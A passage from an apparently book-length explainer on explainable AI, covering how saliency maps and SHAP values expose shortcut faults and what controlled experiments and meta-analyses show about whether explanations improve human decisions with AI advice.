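Rudin comes close to this view when she suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, so that nobody mistakes them for the model's own calculation. But she also objects that an accurate account can leave out too much to be useful. She shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the part of the picture the network used, but they do not show why it ranked one label above the other. The sentence about the high debt similarly leaves out that removing the missed payment would also reverse the refusal.

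## Using explanations to find faults before the tool is used

A loan officer has a few minutes for each file and must accept an explanation more or less as given. The bank's developers and any auditor it hires have weeks and can rerun the model, so they can treat an explanation as a lead. If the lead is wrong, they have wasted an afternoon, but it is worse for them if the explanations look normal when the model is faulty.

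Many of the faults people look for are shortcuts, which are cues that predict the outcome in the data but not in the setting where the tool will be used. A test on held-out cases from the same records usually misses shortcuts, and would have missed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

### From a suspicious input to a confirmed fault

Suppose the bank's model has forty inputs, one of which is the hour of the application. The developers compute SHAP values for 10,000 past applications and average the absolute values for each input. The hour has the fourth-largest average. One developer remembers that the bank advertised on late-night television for a few months, and she suspects that the advertisement attracted people who were already short of money. The campaign is over, so applying late at night should no longer predict much.

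She changes the hour to noon on all the night-time applications and reruns the model. If the average predicted risk falls from 19% to 14%, the model does use the hour. That could still be justified, because night-time applicants might really default more often. So she also checks how many night-time applicants defaulted on loans made after the campaign. If the model predicted 19% for them and only 14% defaulted, she has good evidence of a shortcut.

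### What the COVID-19 models had learned

In 2020, several groups of researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific articles, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. A network could therefore do well by recognising which collection an image came from, without learning anything about the disease.

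The researchers put together a second dataset from one region of Spain, then tested the networks trained on each dataset with images from the other. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over it. A logistic regression fitted to numbers from a neural network did not close the gap.

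DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to see which parts of the images mattered. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but they also often marked arrows, corners, edges and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, but it frequently changed the letters and the image borders too.

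To confirm that the letters mattered, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The positive image's probability fell, but only to about 99%. In another image, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where positive patients' shoulders tended to appear. This raised the predicted probability, but it stayed below 1%.

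The test on the other dataset had already shown that the networks were unreliable. The explanations helped show why and also pointed to a shortcut the test could have missed. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. But some differences between the collections were visible without explaining any model, because their average images showed the different letters and borders.

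In an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, Janizek warns that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many. DeGrave thought these models were rarely or never used in clinical care, though several hospitals had installed at least one, possibly only for research.

### Explanations that improved a factory

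Developers can use the same kind of ranking to find faults in the process that the model describes. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, looked for the causes of defective chips at the manufacturer Hitachi ABB. They had records of 1,197 production batches, with 3,614 measurements from 200 production steps and the yield of each batch (the share of chips that passed the final test). They fitted boosted trees to predict the yield, averaged the sizes of the SHAP values for each measurement, and added up the averages for each step. The total was close to zero for 159 of the steps. An implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon, and an etching step had the two highest totals.

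The engineers could not adjust these measurements directly, but they could choose which machine carried out each step. The SHAP values indicated which machine was best for each step. To test these choices, the company split a new batch of 24 wafers, each yielding 62 chips, into four groups of six. Every other production step was the same for all four groups.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield, rescaled to 0–100 |
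|---|---|---|
| Unfavoured | Unfavoured | 38.2 |
| Favoured | Unfavoured | 50.6 |
| Unfavoured | Favoured | 85.7 |
| Favoured | Favoured | 86.0 |

The gain of 47.8 points is larger than the company could expect in practice, because the first group went through the machines with the worst SHAP values at both steps. The company reported that the two favoured machines reduced the yield loss by 21.7% compared with the average past batch, which had scored 82.1.

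Nearly all of the gain came from the etching machine, although the implantation step had a higher SHAP total. Senoner and colleagues explain that the totals also depend on how often the company had used the bad machines, and it had used the bad implantation machines more often. The company's experts also suggested physical causes: the bad implantation machines were prone to stray particles, and the bad type of etching machine scratched the wafers as it loaded them. The experiment involved only one batch, but it provided evidence about the factory that SHAP values alone could not.

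The company then used the method on a different chip and reduced its yield loss by 51.3%. This figure compares production before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

A simpler model would have missed the most useful finding. Senoner and colleagues also tried the lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak inputs. It kept a single measurement from the implantation step and dropped everything about the etching step. For the second chip, it dropped every input. However, the company might have found the same machines without any model by comparing the machines' average yields at each step.

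*AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper by the developers of a software toolkit, describes another chip factory, where engineers wanted a small decision tree they could read. The developers used an accurate neural network to improve the tree and reported the tree's most important inputs. The engineers then controlled some of these inputs more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

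### Faults that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected shortcuts when they made their saliency maps, because they knew how other researchers had assembled the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who has no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The model had to sort the hand X-rays by bone age, and they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. The other planted cues were stripes and a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the linked category, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

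They then compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue, using a similarity score on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Someone who looked at a tagged image would probably see that the map marked the tag. But the sound model's maps also marked it, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer who trusted the map could reject a model that did not use the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map scored higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

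On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps could not show it, but the faulty and sound models' maps still differed, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. This difference would not help a developer who has only one model and does not know what a sound model's maps would look like.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method in which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the software measures how much the concept affects the prediction. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only when someone had thought to test for them. It did not detect the blur even when someone tested for it.

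Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
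|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. That is fair, but it leaves out a small benefit. Unwarned people who saw saliency maps or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. That difference might make a developer investigate further, but it would hardly stop a hospital from buying the model.

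Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. A developer looking at those explanations might still not notice the shortcut.

### Why it helps to know what to look for

A developer who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can pick out the tagged images, generate explanations for them, and check what happens when the tags are removed. Without that suspicion, she has to come across a tagged image by chance. If 2% of the images have a tag and she looks at the explanation maps for 50 images, there is a 36% chance that she never sees a tagged one. Looking at 200 maps reduces this to about 2%, but she then has to notice a few odd maps among many ordinary ones.

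Even a map that correctly marks the background may not be enough, because it does not show that the blur there is what matters. The developer also needs to know the field well enough to recognize that the cue is irrelevant.

This problem is probably smaller for a bank. A ranked list shows all forty of its inputs by name, so a developer who never thought about the hour of application will still see it near the top. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and do not claim their findings hold for other data. A developer can still miss a shortcut in an input that sounds sensible. For example, if time in the present job predicted default only because one large employer had closed, the developer would probably overlook the shortcut.

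### Testing by subgroup and by site

Developers can also look for faults through subgroup testing, in which they compare the model's errors for different kinds of cases, such as night-time and daytime applicants. *VibE* (2025) describes software that lets developers form subgroups of images and check whether the differences in performance are statistically significant. Subgroup testing measures the harm itself, whereas a high SHAP value for the hour shows only that the model uses it. But the developers again have to think of the right groups. The bank could test a split on each of its forty inputs, though at the usual 5% threshold it should expect about two false alarms even if the model has no faults.

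Subgroup testing also needs cases in which the cue and the outcome do not go together. If every X-ray from a child before puberty has a tag and no other X-ray does, the developers cannot use the held-out images to test how the model handles a tagged X-ray of an older child. They have to add the tag themselves or find images from elsewhere.

Testing at another site does not require anyone to suspect a fault first, so it is a sensible first test for a bank that can get loan records from another region. But a fall in accuracy does not show what is wrong, and it may have a harmless cause. For example, DeGrave and colleagues had to check whether the two datasets defined a COVID-19 case differently. The gap in accuracy remained when they changed the definition in the Spanish data to require signs that a radiologist had noted.

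Developers can test a dataset for shortcuts before they train the real model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that can detect only one kind of cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a model can distinguish positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset made by computer scientists, but none in three datasets made by medical professionals. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) similarly checks how well a model does on a collection of fake news when given only each article's metadata. A bank could train a model on only the hour, branch and browser type. If that model predicted default well, the developers would have reason to examine those inputs.

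A model may not use every shortcut that exists in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test whether a shortcut exists and whether the model uses it, without relying on feature attributions. They worked with a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide, among other things, whether the sentences contradict each other. A language model first proposes cues, each written as a small program that can test any text. For example, the word "never" is much more common in pairs that contradict each other. Statistical tests remove the cues that do not predict the answer. A language model then edits each remaining cue out of the text while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the prediction changes.

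This confirmed nine of ten cues for one classifier, BERT, and six for another, RoBERTa, trained on the same data. The cues were already in the data and their total number is unknown, so these counts do not measure how many the method missed. To repair the classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained part of each one on examples balanced for the confirmed cues. This improved accuracy on a test of misleading sentence pairs by up to 12.6 percentage points.

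Explanations can also help developers choose which subgroups to test. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) makes two maps for each image, one showing where a known shortcut affects the prediction and the other showing where the real task does, then groups images with similar maps. Some of these groups were small but contained a large share of the test errors, so an auditor with time to inspect only a few hundred images could start with those.

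## Testing whether people decide better with the explanation

An explanation can describe the model accurately without improving the loan officer's decisions. So after the developers have fixed the faults they can find, the bank has to test the officers and the tool together.

Suppose the officers get 70% of decisions right on their own, 78% when they see the tool's predictions, and 79% when they also see explanations. The bank could truthfully say that its explained tool raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, but 8 of those points came from the predictions alone. To learn what the explanations add, the bank has to compare explained predictions with the same predictions unexplained. Many studies instead compare explained predictions with no predictions, which makes explanations look more useful than they are.

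*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reports an early experiment with real datasets that compared people who decided without help, people who saw a model's predictions, and people who saw the predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, and explanations made no significant difference to this ability.

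### Pooling the experiments

Haag's meta-analysis statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. It includes only experiments in which people chose between two options, one of them correct, and saw the explanation while deciding. Each person worked under only one condition, so nobody could apply what they had learned from the explanations to the unexplained cases.

The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to standardised mean differences. Each is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much accuracy varies from person to person.

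| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4,589 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 |

If people's scores follow a bell curve, an average person with explained advice would do better than about 70% of people without any advice, but only 54% of people with unexplained advice. The predictions themselves seem to provide most of the benefit, though subtracting one row from the other would not give their exact effect because the two rows come from partly different studies.

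The estimate stayed small, between 0.08 and 0.10, when Haag left out one result at a time, so it does not depend on any single study. It was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, which Haag rated by looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or the removal of participants after the experiment. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The low-risk studies are therefore compatible with no average benefit or a small one, but hardly with a large one.

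Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported similar results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their meta-analysis found that explained AI improved people's performance, but not significantly more than predictions alone did. Its estimate of the effect of explanations was similarly small, and Haag thinks it was probably not significant because the meta-analysis included only nine articles.

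Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and the differences were not significant. The estimates for the last two are too imprecise to show that the formats work equally well. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type alone. A counterfactual might help someone explore a problem but slow down someone who only has to classify a case.

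Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the averages provide little evidence about interpretable models. Some of the "unexplained" tools displayed a confidence score, which might have given people part of the benefit of an explanation. Haag could not test whether users' knowledge of AI or the tool's accuracy made a difference, because too few studies reported them.

### Clinicians and a biased model

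Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect people from a bad tool, which an average over many experiments does not show. Their randomised trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, describes the procedure. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They judged the first two patients without help, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the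 predictions alone.

Three of the cases came with predictions from systematically biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US government health agency. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were saliency maps, and this model's maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of signs of lung disease.

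Without any tool, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The clinicians who saw saliency maps did slightly better with both models. But with the biased model they were right only about 64% of the time, and would have done much better without the tool. The researchers did not find that explanations significantly reduced the harm. The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients did not have.

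Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice that the model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and she was surprised that they kept relying on it. She points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Here they had to infer from a mark over the bones that the model was using the patient's age.

The trial was an online survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. On a ward, the harm might be smaller because doctors can order more tests or ask a colleague, or larger because they may be busier. The trial tested only saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether a plain sentence about the patient's age would have worked better.

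### Written rationales

A written rationale can include such a reason explicitly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge used-car prices. The participants were 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. All of them saw a verdict on each listing from the language model GPT-5.1, and half also saw its reasons. Three independent car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model's verdict was right 75% of the time.

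| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice corrected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rationales raised overall accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points. This was significant by the one-sided test the researchers had specified in advance, but only borderline by the more usual two-sided test. The whole gain came from people following correct advice more often. They corrected wrong advice slightly less often when they saw reasons for it, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that rationales help people spot errors.

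People given rationales would still have done better by accepting every recommendation. The tool was right 75% of the time, and no group averaged more than 66.9% accuracy. Participants rejected the recommendation in 30.5% of all decisions, and it was correct in about two-thirds of those cases.

Half of the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Seeing these verdicts raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they corrected from 41.9% to 35.8%. People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had selected the listings so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

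In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They received advice from GPT-4o, an older language model. Some people saw only its prediction, while others also saw a rationale that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

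The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People followed the tool more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw the prediction alone. An unplanned analysis suggested that these people followed more of both the wrong and the right predictions. Fewer people outperformed the tool in the two groups with persuasive rationales (23% and 24%) than in the groups with neutral rationales (31%) or none (30%), but these differences were not significant.

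With 80 people seeing each kind of display, this experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more between two groups, so it cannot rule out a benefit as small as Haag's 0.09. In both experiments, rationales made people rely more on the tool but did not clearly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Studies that report larger gains

Some medical studies look much more favourable. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 healthcare providers to diagnose strep throat from a patient's symptoms and a smartphone photograph of the throat. For the first four patients, they saw the Centor Score, a simple points score that doctors already use. For the other four, they saw a prediction from a mock AI tool with one of three kinds of supporting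 information.

| Support | Strep cases identified | Patients without strep correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Centor Score | 10% | 75% |
| AI prediction and the tool's general accuracy | 62% | 77% |
| AI prediction and feature attribution | 60% | 65% |
| AI prediction and similar cases | 62% | 90% |

The large rise from 10% to about 60% does not measure the effect of explanation, because providers who saw only the tool's general accuracy, with no reasons for individual predictions, identified just as many cases of strep as the other AI groups. Seeing similar cases may have helped providers with patients who did not have strep, but the only significant difference between the AI groups for those patients was between similar cases and feature attributions.

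The Centor Score was also a weak baseline. For patients with strep, the screen showed a likelihood of only 11% to 17%, which a provider could reasonably take as advice to answer "no". The AI tool showed "positive" or "negative", and its answer was always correct because the researchers had written it by hand. The study therefore cannot show what providers would do with wrong advice. It does show why a test should measure more than diagnostic accuracy. Providers recommended a confirmatory test for 30% of patients without strep when they used the Centor Score and for 51% when they used the AI with feature attributions, so many of the more accurate diagnoses would not have saved the patient a clinic visit.

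Gomez and colleagues cite a similar comparison for skin cancer. Doctors diagnosed more accurately with the AI's probabilities for several diagnoses than with no support, but a single probability of malignancy or a set of similar images did not improve their accuracy. Because the comparison was again with no support, it shows that the form of the advice can matter, but not how much an explanation adds.

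*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured diagnostic performance or decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. But the review counts improvements over either an unexplained tool or no tool.

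In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a saliency map accompanied the prediction. The review counts the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but the map added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also worked through the three conditions in that order, so any benefit of practice would have favoured the map.

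Another reviewed study tested an AI tool with saliency maps in a working emergency department. The model was highly accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. An explanation cannot improve decisions if people do not act on the advice, and an online experiment may not reveal that they don't.

### Why the reviews disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results than the imaging review. It included 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with an unexplained tool.

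| Review | Compared explained advice with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | no advice | 0.52 standard deviations better |
| Haag | unexplained advice | 0.09 standard deviations better |
| Schemmer and colleagues | unexplained advice | no detectable effect |
| Jackson and colleagues | unexplained advice | 5 studies better, 6 no effect, 2 worse |
| Ud Din and colleagues | unexplained advice or no advice | 23 studies better, 6 mixed, 4 no effect, 1 worse |

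The choice of comparison accounts for much of the disagreement. Study size probably matters too. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, whereas the median study in the imaging review had ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies in that review at high risk of bias. If Haag's pattern holds for medical images, such studies will tend to exaggerate what explanations add.

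Counting studies can also mislead in the opposite direction. If explanations improve accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, an experiment with 60 people in each group would find a significant improvement only about 7% of the time. Six studies that found no effect are therefore weak evidence that explanations do nothing, and a meta-analysis can detect a small benefit that most of its individual studies miss.

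The results also depend on how often the advice is wrong. In two of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations led clinicians to accept more of the right advice, which improved their performance. In three, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. A researcher who includes few wrong predictions will mostly see the benefit. At the rates in the used-car experiment, rationales would improve accuracy by 4.7 points if the tool were always right, but by 1.9 points if it were right 60% of the time.

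Results also depend on who the participants are. In two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong advice. In another, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help less experienced clinicians. This fits the earlier argument that people need some knowledge to check an explanation against. A bank should therefore be cautious about applying results from online volunteers to experienced loan officers.

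The evidence for explanations looks most favourable when it relies on opinions. Of the 22 imaging studies that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful, 20 had positive results. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions, and only two of those found that they did. In one of the other four, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

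### Setting up a test

The bank can avoid most of these problems by running its own experiment. It randomly assigns loan officers to one of two versions of the screen, identical except that one includes the explanation. If the bank let officers choose their version, or gave the explanations to its best branch, it could not separate the effect of the explanation from the differences between officers. If it also wants to know whether the predictions help, it can add a group with no tool.

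The bank could also show another group of officers false explanations, taken from other applicants' files. If these officers did as well as those who saw genuine explanations, the content of the genuine explanations could not be what helped. Random highlights in hotel reviews, for example, helped people almost as much as real ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test for a tool that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the listed reasons and their contributions, and experts checked that the result did not happen to describe a plausible patient. Clinicians then chose doses for ten cases without knowing that the explanations were false. The bank should use false explanations only with past applications, so that nobody loses a loan because of them.

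The files must include some that the tool got wrong. If the tool is right 85% of the time, 20 random files will contain about three errors, which is too few to learn much about how an officer handles them. The bank can include more errors, but officers may become unusually suspicious if half the advice is bad. Mishra and colleagues' share of one wrong recommendation in four is a reasonable compromise. The errors should be ones the tool really makes, including any systematic ones, because officers may catch a random error more easily than a consistent bias against night-time applicants.

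The bank should score officers' decisions separately for cases where the tool's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, then use the earlier formula to estimate how many decisions would be correct at the tool's real accuracy. An overall score from the test files would be misleading because the tool is wrong more often in those files than in officers' normal work.

Feedback can also distort the result. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, so participants could gradually learn how reliable the tool was. A loan officer may wait months or years to find out whether a borrower defaults, so the bank should withhold the correct answers until the experiment is over.

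### Recording time, confidence and first choices

Researchers often assume that people read the explanations, and Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed so too in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They each made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice.

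The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases. The test was rather harsh, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. But a bank that found no benefit from its explanations would want to know whether officers had read them and found them useless or had never read them.

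People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those who took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. Difficult cases probably take longer and lead to more mistakes, so this does not show that reading does harm. To find out how much time the explanation adds, the bank has to compare the randomly assigned groups. In this study, people took about four times as long over their final choice with a text explanation as with none, and about three times as long with a bar chart. They took roughly half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

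If people choose once before they see the advice and again afterwards, the bank can tell when the advice changed their minds. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, and they almost never changed their answer when the AI agreed with them. But deciding first may change how people use the advice. The bank should ask for a first choice from both groups or from neither, preferably whichever it plans to do in normal work.

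Recording officers' confidence is useful if the bank compares it with their accuracy. Officers who become more confident in their right decisions but not in their wrong ones have learned something about when to trust the tool. If they become equally confident in both, their managers may find it harder to tell which decisions need a second look. Marusich and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence after every choice and found no evidence that rationales substantially changed how well confidence matched accuracy.

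Asking officers whether they like or understand the explanation can't replace these measurements. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's opinions of a tool did not predict how well they decided with it. In that work, good results on a substitute task, such as guessing what the model will predict, also did not carry over to the real decisions.

### How many people to test

For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of people needed in each is

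n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the standardised mean difference the bank wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it is real.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.52, explained advice against no advice | about 60 |
| 0.09, explained against unexplained advice | about 1,900 |
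| 0.05, the same in studies at low risk of bias | about 6,300 |

Few banks have 3,800 loan officers to test. An experiment with 60 people in each group could show that a tool with explanations is better than no tool, but it would probably fail to detect the average benefit of the explanations themselves. Researchers who want a clear result from a small sample therefore have a reason to compare the explained tool with no tool, even though that comparison is less informative.

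A small standardised difference can still be worth having. In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point. Over 10,000 loan applications, that would mean about 100 more correct decisions.

The bank can make such a gain easier to detect by asking each officer to judge more files. Each participant in the used-car experiment made only 16 decisions, so chance would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 points even if they were all equally good at the task. With 100 decisions each, the standard deviation would be about 5 points. A gain of one point would then be about 0.2 standard deviations, and the bank would need fewer than 400 officers in each group. It would need more if the officers differed a lot in skill.

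The bank's test also needs a variety of applications. Mishra and colleagues found that accuracy varied a great deal between listings but hardly at all between people after adjusting for the listings. If all the officers judged the same ten applications, the bank might learn only that the explanation helped with those ten. Mishra and colleagues drew each person's 16 listings from a pool of 64.

The bank could also have each officer judge some files with explanations and others without, in random order, and compare that officer's decisions on the two sets. This takes fewer people, but an officer who learns from the explanations that recent job changes matter may apply that to the files without explanations. The unexplained decisions would then improve too, and the explanations would look less useful than they are. Haag excluded experiments of this kind for a similar reason.

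A bank with only 40 officers can test whether explanations change how often they correct wrong advice. If the bank splits them into two groups of 20 and each officer judges 120 files, 30 of them with wrong advice, each group makes 600 decisions about wrong advice. That is enough to detect a rise in the correction rate from 40% to about 48%, or a fall to about 32%, provided that the officers do not differ greatly in how readily they question the tool.

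## Presenting advice in other ways

If a bank tests explanations and finds that they add little, it can look for ones that officers can check more easily, or change what else officers see and when they see it. It can also have officers and the tool assess each application separately, then combine their answers using a fixed rule.

### When an explanation makes checking easy

An explanation is most likely to reduce over-reliance when using it to check the advice takes much less effort than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that accepting advice takes no effort. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the possible benefit, often unconsciously. If reading an explanation takes about as long as working out the answer, many people will not check the advice.

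They tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. They could check the suggestion by following the path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and in an unplanned analysis they were also more accurate. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the path saves little work there.

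Writing the same path out in words ("left, up, right") removed the benefit, because people then had to trace every step themselves. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If a fifth of the suggestions are wrong, checking every maze instead of accepting every suggestion earns at most 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents more at the lower one.

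In these experiments, every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. Most real explanations don't expose errors this way. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that people can use them to verify the advice. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In eight, people with explained advice outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In three of those eight, so did people who saw only predictions and confidence scores. The other five involved mazes and several kinds of question answering, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking in all five.

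The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. Outperforming both the AI alone and people alone is also a demanding standard, and an explanation can improve decisions without meeting it.

A person can fully check a maze solution by following the highlighted path, but nothing in a loan file can prove that a 23% risk of default is right. The loan officer can check that the late payments happened, and may discover that one was the bank's mistake, but even if every listed fact is true, the officer still won't know whether this applicant will repay. The outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was right either, because most people with a 23% risk repay.

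Some of a caseworker's questions are like mazes, in that a proposed answer is easy to check. If a tool reports that a doctor's letter confirms a claimant's disability and quotes the sentence, the caseworker can check this by reading one line. Fok and Weld include quotations from trusted sources among the rare kinds of explanation that allow such checking.

### Showing how likely the advice is to be right

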